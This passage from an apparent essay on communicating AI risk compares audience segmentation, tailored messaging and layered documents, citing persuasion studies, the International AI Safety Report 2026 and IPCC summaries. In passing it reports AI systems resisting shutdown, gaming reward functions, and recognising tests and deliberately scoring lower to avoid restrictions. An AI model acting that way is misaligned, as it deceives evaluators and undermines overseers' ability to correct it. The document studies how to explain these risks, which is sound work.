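Three groups use AI at almost the same rate, yet their concern ranges from 27% to 81%. Diffusion treats this as evidence against the deficit model and says of Pragmatic Sceptics that "they know what AI can do, and that is precisely why they worry". The survey can't support that explanation, because using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works. Diffusion's British literacy score doesn't support it either, since it is again an average of familiarity ratings, although the report calls it "demonstrated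 understanding".

Of the five British messages, the one about keeping AI under human control and preventing "runaway risks" had the lowest final slider score, an average of 66.1 out of 100. Diffusion concludes that arguments about long-term risk engage people who already follow AI closely and largely fail to reach the rest. If so, knowing how familiar an audience is with AI would help communicators choose which warning to send. But Hopeful Regulators, the group that liked the message most, finished at 67.9, less than two points above the average. Alarmed Populists, only about half of whom had ever used AI, gave the message 77 when people rated it again after it ended.

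One focus group participant dismissed the danger because "you can just turn it off". Diffusion treats such remarks as a rejection of the whole subject. But this one could equally come from not knowing that AI can act to prevent its own shutdown, which most Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey didn't know. Telling this listener that fact might do more than switching to a different theme, but Diffusion didn't test a message that included it.

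### Other divisions of the public over AI

Researchers were grouping people by their views on AI before ChatGPT existed. According to Rafe and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2022) identified five groups in a 2020 survey of 2,700 US adults about AI's risks and benefits: negative (33%), ambivalent (29%), tepid (24%), ambiguous (8%) and indifferent (7%).

Rafe and colleagues found four groups in the 2024 Pew data: Moderate Skeptics (18%), Concerned Pragmatists (43%), AI Ambivalent (11%) and Extreme Alarm (29%). They studied these groups to help communication about self-driving cars, and found that the people most alarmed by AI also saw speeding, drink-driving and other road dangers as more serious. They argue that the groups differ in kind, not just in how concerned they are.

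Their own results make that doubtful. On all six questions about specific AI risks, Moderate Skeptics typically answered "somewhat concerned", Concerned Pragmatists "very concerned" and Extreme Alarm "extremely concerned", so the groups look very much like points on a single scale of concern. Some people also choose the strongest answer to almost any question, which could help explain why people who were alarmed about AI tended to be alarmed about driving too.

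The Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the researchers behind the comparison of six AI risk themes, looked for potential activists. It surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and asked them to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that the analysis produced 20 groups, and that Seismic selected five for their concern about AI, the exposure of their jobs and their readiness to take civic action, so the five don't cover the whole public.

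Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) focuses on five groups: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI avidly and trust it more than most people do, but are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The foundation says it wants to create urgency and encourage action, and its founder described the five groups as places where public opinion is "tinder-dry". Ignoring the other 15 groups makes sense for that purpose, but an organisation with a duty to inform everyone would need to know about them.

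None of these studies grouped people by a test of what they know about AI. The findings may help a campaigner choose a theme, but they can't show who needs a plain version and who could use a technical one.

### What matched messages gain in health and politics

Health researchers have the longest record of testing tailored messages. In *Does Tailoring Matter?*, Noar, Benac and Harris (2007) combined 57 studies of printed health materials and found that tailoring improved people's behaviour, with an effect size of r = 0.074. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a person given tailored material would do better than a person in the comparison group about 54 times in 100. The gain is small, but it can be worthwhile when software can produce millions of leaflets cheaply and the outcome is giving up smoking.

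It's uncertain how much of that gain would carry over to AI warnings. The health materials typically drew on a person's own habits and reasons for not changing them, and often gave personal feedback. A smoker can learn about her own smoking from a leaflet, but a warning about losing control of AI contains little that is specific to one reader, except perhaps which ideas it needs to explain.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested political adverts in advance and used the results to predict which one would work best on each person. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), they compared this targeting with simpler approaches, including showing everybody the advert that did best overall. When all the adverts addressed the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average. If an ordinary advert moved opinion by three points, a targeted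 one would move it by about five.

The advantage of targeting, however, appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested, and choosing the advert by more than one characteristic did not increase it. A campaign that benefits from targeting may therefore need only two or three versions of its advert and one fact about each person. It would still have to test the adverts first, because nobody can tell from a description of a group which one its members will find persuasive.

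### Messages that a language model personalises

Language models can write a different message for every reader with little extra work. It is less clear whether readers find those messages more convincing.

In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across several small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages had more influence than unmatched ones. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 personal details about some of their 8,587 participants. Its political messages were persuasive overall, but the ones that used the details were not significantly more persuasive than the ones that didn't.

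Conversations allow more adjustment than a single message. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. With basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64% of debates, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive. This suggests that the personal details helped, though the study mainly compared GPT-4 with people, not GPT-4 with and without the details.

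In the largest test, however, personalising conversations added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 77,000 people talking to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence, made much more difference than personalisation did.

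Today's models are more capable than the ones in these experiments and may be better at using information about a reader. The experiments matched messages to personality, demographics or politics, but didn't test whether a model could explain an AI risk better by adapting to what the reader already understood. Adapting to knowledge could help even if the other kinds of personalisation don't, because a missing fact can stop a reader from following an argument.

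### Finding the people in each group

A survey shows how large a group is but not who belongs to it, so campaigns usually have to guess who does from people's age, sex, location or news sources.

Demographic details are a poor guide to which group a person belongs to. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict this from ten characteristics, including age, education, income and party. Their predictions scored 0.025 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the size of each group and 1 is perfect. Men's odds of being in the least worried group rather than the largest one were about twice women's, but education made no reliable difference.

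Choosing a platform helps only a little more. Diffusion recommends taking differences in platform use into account, but while two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists in Britain use Facebook, so does more than half of every other group with published figures. Multiplying the groups' sizes by their Facebook use shows that Disengaged Traditionalists make up at most 29% of the site's users. Pragmatic Sceptics, who are the most likely to use Reddit, make up at most 36% of its users. A post meant for either group would therefore be seen mostly by people outside it.

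A short questionnaire is more accurate, but people have to fill it in, and the 15-question climate version still put 16% of people in the wrong group. In the earlier worked example, tailoring could work despite that error rate if informed readers made up 40% of the audience, but not if they made up 5%.

Messages that reach the wrong people can also cause resentment. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Hersh and Schaffner tested how voters respond to appeals aimed at particular groups. Voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general message, and those who saw an appeal to another group rated the candidate low enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

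A British message about protecting workers from AI had a similar result. It opened with a patriotic passage and then attacked global corporations. Both Alarmed Populists and Hopeful Regulators approved of it, scoring it 79 and 70 out of 100. But several people in later focus groups disliked the opening, and a council officer in Birmingham said, "It's not a message that's been written for us. It's written about us." An employment lawyer suggested replacing the patriotic passage with a list of people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms, which would have made the message for everyone.

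### When tailoring changes the claim

The council officer's complaint is partly about condescension. Deciding for other people what they can't handle is condescending, even though plain writing in itself isn't. Someone who learns that an organisation gave her a simpler text because of her age or postcode may feel that it judged her incapable of reading the full one, and the organisation may also be wrong about her.

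A more serious objection is that segmentation can be used to manipulate people. It can reveal which fear or resentment will move a group, whether or not that feeling is relevant to the danger. Diffusion advises British politicians to keep the phrase "US tech billionaires" as a "motivational trigger" for when they need to move people. Readers can't easily allow for such choices because they see only the version meant for them.

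Messages for different audiences may also contradict each other. Diffusion suggests that people who see AI as fake or overhyped could respond to a campaign against corporate "snake oil". It recommends showing Alarmed Populists, who fear an uncontrollable force, proof that humans are in charge. Both messages have some truth, since companies can exaggerate one product while another is dangerous. But anyone who saw both could reasonably ask whether the campaigners think AI is too weak or too powerful, and might stop believing them about either.

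Defenders of tailoring can reply that changing the vocabulary is different from changing the claim. If a technical report says that a model "exploited a flaw in its reward function in 4% of test runs", a plain version could say that the system found a way to cheat on its score in about one test out of 25. Both readers learn the same thing, and the organisation could print the two sentences side by side without embarrassment. A version that said only that "AI systems cheat" would drop the frequency and make a different claim.

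An organisation can check this by asking readers of each version what could go wrong, how likely it is, how sure the experts are and what anyone could do about it. If the two sets of answers agree, the versions differ only in how they explain the risk. The reply doesn't apply to a campaign that tells parents only about chatbots and children, and tells engineers only about extinction. Every sentence in both versions might be true, but the two audiences would worry about different things and not know that the campaign had chosen which risks each of them heard about.

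## Serving several levels of knowledge with one publication

A parent and an engineer who receive different warnings about AI can't easily compare them. If both receive the same layered message, each can read the part meant mainly for the other. But the short top layer has to be accurate by itself, because many people will read nothing else.

### How to build the layers

Each layer should answer the question a reader is likely to have after reading the one above it. The example below is about AI systems that can detect when they are being tested, and uses evidence from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

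| Reader's question | Text of the layer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Some AI systems can tell a test from ordinary use, so a safety test may miss dangerous behaviour. |
| Why would it miss it? | A test can look artificial. A system that notices may behave one way in the test and another way with real users. |
| What is the evidence? | OpenAI's o3 model, given tasks that made little sense, wrote in its reasoning that they might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results come from tests and experiments, and don't show how much danger real safety tests have missed. |
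| Where can I check? | Links to the technical papers, with the instructions the models received and the full results. |

Readers may stop after any row, so each row should refine the one above it without contradicting it. "AI systems cheat on safety tests" would be a bad first row because the third row would contradict part of it. The actual first row uses "some" and "may", which prepare readers for the limits explained in the third.

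A writer can't put every caveat in the top layer of a publication, but it should include those that would change a reader's idea of how likely the danger is, how bad it could be or what to do about it. To check whether the top layer is missing one of these, the writer can show it alone to some people and the whole document to others, then ask both groups the same questions about the risk. The second group should know more, but its answers shouldn't contradict the first group's.

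### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose main readers are policymakers. A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), announced it. The report itself offers several levels of detail: one page of key developments, a three-page executive summary, a box of key information at the start of each section, about 130 pages of main text and a long list of references.

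The table follows one subject, loss of control, through three of these layers.

| | Executive summary | Box at the start of the section | Text of the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | As in the box |
| Worst outcome | Not given | Some experts take seriously the marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Some experts find extinction plausible |
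| Expert disagreement | Not given | Opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" | Sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour |
| Today's systems | Lack the necessary abilities, but are improving | Show early signs of them | Show rudimentary forms in laboratories, and typically fail in basic ways or get caught |

The layers don't contradict each other, but people who read only the executive summary won't learn that some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, or that others find this implausible. The risk will look smaller and less disputed to them than it is.

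The same summary mentions that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission. One more sentence on loss of control would have been enough: "Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider that implausible."

A finding about software has the opposite problem. The page of key developments states that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a human programmer about half an hour. The section on current capabilities explains that the best systems had an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes, and a 50% rate on tasks of just over two hours. A later section adds that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the test tasks lacked the complications of real work, such as incomplete information.

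Few managers would describe a programmer who fails at one job in five as reliable. Here the top layer makes AI look more capable than the evidence beneath it does, so the report's simplifications don't all skew readers' impressions in the same direction.

The figures also went out of date quickly. They rest on research published before December 2025, and by the end of 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report's chair and lead writers had already acknowledged, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the field moves too fast for one edition a year, and had begun publishing shorter updates. Updating a layered document takes more care than updating a leaflet, since one new result may require a change in every layer.

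### The IPCC's summaries for policymakers

Climate scientists have used this format for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, opens each of its very long reports with a summary for policymakers. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, call this summary the most widely read section and the main starting point for communicating the rest.

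They measured how hard these summaries are to read with the Flesch formula, in which higher scores mean easier text:

**Reading ease** = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The 20 summaries from the IPCC's first five rounds of reports averaged about 20 points for readability, according to Pacific Standard's *Who Can Understand This Climate Change Report?* One summary, on ways to limit climate change, scored 6.7. Articles on climate change scored around 40 in quality newspapers and 50 in tabloids.

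Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that the IPCC's summaries mostly became more accessible with revision and ended up about as readable as a World Bank report. That may be good enough for civil servants, but it's far too hard for a public warning. The difficulty doesn't seem to come from repeated revision by many people.

The formula measures only word and sentence length. "The model learned to game its reward" scores 91, much easier than a tabloid, although some readers will think it is about video games. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that research in education and law supports such formulas, but that their value for judging plain-language summaries remains unproven. A score of 20 is a good reason to shorten the sentences, but even a score of 91 doesn't show that readers will understand the text.

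Even so, the top layer should be easy for everyone to read. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, a study of the forms people sign before medical research, reports that about half of US adults read at the level of 13- or 14-year-olds and that most consent forms are harder to read than that. The phrase "universal precaution" comes from infection control, where staff take the same care with every patient because they can't tell who is infectious. A publisher who can't tell which readers will struggle has the same reason to write simply for all of them.

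Probability words are harder to simplify because they already look simple. The IPCC gives them fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that members of the public in 24 countries generally interpreted these terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words. A reader who sees "very likely" in the top layer may not look for a definition further down, so the top layer should include the number too.

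There is no agreed probability of loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives none in its section on the subject. A writer could instead give the range of experts' estimates and test whether readers understand that the range reflects disagreement.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* randomly assigned adults in the United States and Norway to read one of six summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summaries differed in how they described the uncertainty and whether they included a margin of error. The same method could compare an AI warning that includes a sentence on expert disagreement with one that doesn't.

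### Simpler summaries and what they cost

A plain top layer should help novices, but it could leave out too much or make its authors look less competent. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) tested some of these effects with *PNAS*, an American science journal that prints a short statement of each paper's importance, written for non-specialists, beside the technical abstract.

The scientists' versions of these statements were barely easier to read than their abstracts. Across 34,584 papers, the statements averaged 13.0 on the Flesch scale and the abstracts 12.5, so both were harder than a typical IPCC summary. Markowitz then had the language model GPT-4 write statements from 800 abstracts, using the journal's instructions. Those statements were easier to read, averaging 17.6, and used more common words, but they were still hard.

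In the experiment on comprehension, 250 US adults each read statements, some written by the scientists and some by GPT-4, about five papers. They then answered a multiple-choice question and summarised each paper in their own words. Their summaries were more accurate when they had read GPT-4's version. They also did better on the multiple-choice question, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

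The experiment probably overstates the benefit of an ordinary rewrite, because Markowitz chose the 20 pairs of texts that differed most in vocabulary. Language models also graded the summaries. Each multiple-choice question had to have an answer in both texts, so the questions couldn't test whether the simpler text had left out anything important.

Simpler texts had a mixed effect on their authors' reputation. In an earlier experiment with 274 people, readers of the simpler texts rated the authors about a quarter of a point higher on credibility and trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, but slightly lower on intelligence. In the larger set of texts, the only clear change in reputation was a 0.17-point drop in perceived intelligence. A campaign could easily accept that drop if its readers understood more.

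All these judgments came from the public. Markowitz didn't ask specialists whether the simpler texts were accurate or whether they thought less of the authors, but suggests that future studies have experts rate the summaries. It is therefore unknown whether simpler writing lowers experts' opinion of a text or its authors. A layered document should limit any such effect, because a specialist who finds the top layer crude can check the evidence underneath.

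In other research, by Guo and colleagues, readers understood human-written summaries better than a language model's, although they rated the two kinds about equally (cited in Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026, *RELAY*). The results may differ because the models were compared with different kinds of human writing. Scientists wrote the *PNAS* statements for other scientists outside their field, so a model could improve on them without being especially clear. Guo and colleagues' result is also a reason to test what readers understood, not just ask whether they liked the text.

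### Chatbots as explainers

A chatbot can write a new layer whenever a reader asks for one. Someone who doesn't know what "training" means can say so and get an explanation, then ask why the makers don't just test the system. A leaflet writer has to predict such questions, which experts do badly because of the curse of knowledge.

The largest test of learning from chatbots covered here is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on all four topics before and after, so the two topics each person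 hadn't researched served as a comparison.

Doing research helped people tell true statements from false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 on the researchers' scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

"As effectively" slightly overstates this result. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. That interval is wider than the range of differences the researchers had decided beforehand were too small to matter. The experiment is better evidence that the chatbots didn't leave people misinformed than that they were exactly as good as searching.

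People also agreed more with progressive political statements after doing their research with either tool. An explanation of a contested subject can evidently shift opinions even when readers only wanted to learn facts. A public body that offers a chatbot to inform people about AI should therefore measure changes in opinion as well as knowledge.

Chan and colleagues tested whether adapting an explanation to each reader improves understanding. Fifty Americans without medical training first read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other pieces of research, they put at least three questions to a chatbot, which then wrote a summary based on the conversation. They understood these three better than the first three.

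Several things besides the adapted text could have improved the result. The personalised summaries always came second, and participants read them after discussing the research with the chatbot. Only 50 of the 128 people who qualified finished the study, and they were probably more motivated than the rest. The result supports the combination of questions, answers and adapted summary, but doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed.

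People may also need some experience or interest to benefit. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, participants liked that it helped them get past difficult terms. But people who used chatbots daily had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge compared with those who rarely or never used them. These gains were self-reported, and daily users may be more inclined to credit a chatbot for what they know. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with language models, concludes that users' engagement and sense of political competence matter more for learning than the explanations do.

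If the same is true of AI risk, chatbots could widen the knowledge gap, because curious readers will ask several questions and uninterested ones will ask none. All of these experiments were about politics or health. AI risk differs from most of their topics because experts dispute some of the central claims and the chatbot is itself an example of the technology being discussed.

### What can go wrong with a chatbot's explanation

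Chatbots make things up, and novices are least able to notice. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) identifies invented facts and bias as risks of using language models to tailor answers to readers' levels of expertise. Chan and colleagues found that personalising health summaries can make both problems worse by adding false claims and reinforcing what the user already believed.

A model can reinforce beliefs by agreeing with the user. Someone who types "AI fears are just hype, aren't they?" may get a different answer from someone who asks whether AI will kill everyone. Luettgau and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in a separate experiment with 1,711 people. They told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. People's beliefs were not measurably less accurate under either instruction than with the ordinary version. That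 is mildly reassuring, but the sessions were short and the participants were researching specific facts, so the result may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot about AI every evening for a year.

Accurate answers can still differ in emphasis. If two neighbours ask about the dangers of AI, one might hear mostly about fraud and the other about extinction. A campaign that tells parents and engineers about different risks has the same problem, but here nobody planned the difference and nobody has a record of both versions. With a layered document, critics can read everything the publisher has told any reader.

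The company behind a chatbot also has an interest in how the chatbot describes AI risk, and it chooses the model's training and instructions. Customers may stay longer if the product sounds safe. The company could also gain from alarm, since a system that might escape human control sounds powerful. Users can't tell from a fluent answer whether either interest has influenced it.

An honest answer may also fail because people judge information by what they know of its source, as the Cumbrian farmers did. Research on chatbots can raise similar doubts. One of the British study's nine authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the models tested. Readers of the study should know this, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

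A publisher can reduce these problems by putting a chatbot next to its document and instructing it to answer from the text and link to the passage it used. Readers could then check the answer against the published text, which is the same for everyone. The chatbot could still misread the passage, so the publisher would need to test it with real questions from novices.

None of this helps the half of US adults who don't use chatbots, including those who have never heard of them. A printed leaflet or a radio interview may reach these people, and either can give the same plain account that opens a layered document.

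### When one document can replace several

The invented scores from the first worked example can be used to compare layering with tailoring. Novices were 60% of the audience and scored 10 with the plain message. Informed readers scored 2 with the plain message and 6 with the technical one. Suppose that everyone reads the plain layer, and that a fraction r of informed readers continues to the technical layer and gets its full benefit:

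**Layered result** = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (2 + 4r) = 6.8 + 1.6r

If nobody reads past the first layer, the document does as well as one plain message for everybody. If every informed reader continues, it reaches 8.4, the same as perfect tailoring. Unlike tailoring, layering can do worse than the plain message only if the extra layers put people off reading the first.

Tailoring scores 8.4 − 5.8e when a fraction e of each group gets the wrong version, so layering scores higher when e is more than about 0.28 × (1 − r), where r is the fraction of informed readers who continue. If half of them continue, layering scores higher once more than 14% of people get the wrong version, which is slightly below the error rate of the 15-question climate questionnaire. If only a tenth continue, tailoring scores higher until about 25% of people get the wrong version.

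A publisher can estimate r by counting how many people open the second layer of a web page, although the count will include novices. These numbers understate the importance of the top layer, since journalists and officials often work from summaries. If extinction and expert disagreement appear only in the lower layers, many of the articles and speeches that reach everyone else will omit them.

Layering can replace tailoring only when readers need different amounts of detail about the same claim. It can't help people who need the document in another language or from a messenger they trust. It also works badly when groups have to do different things. A bank that must replace its encryption this month needs its own instructions, not instructions placed underneath a paragraph telling the public there is no immediate threat.
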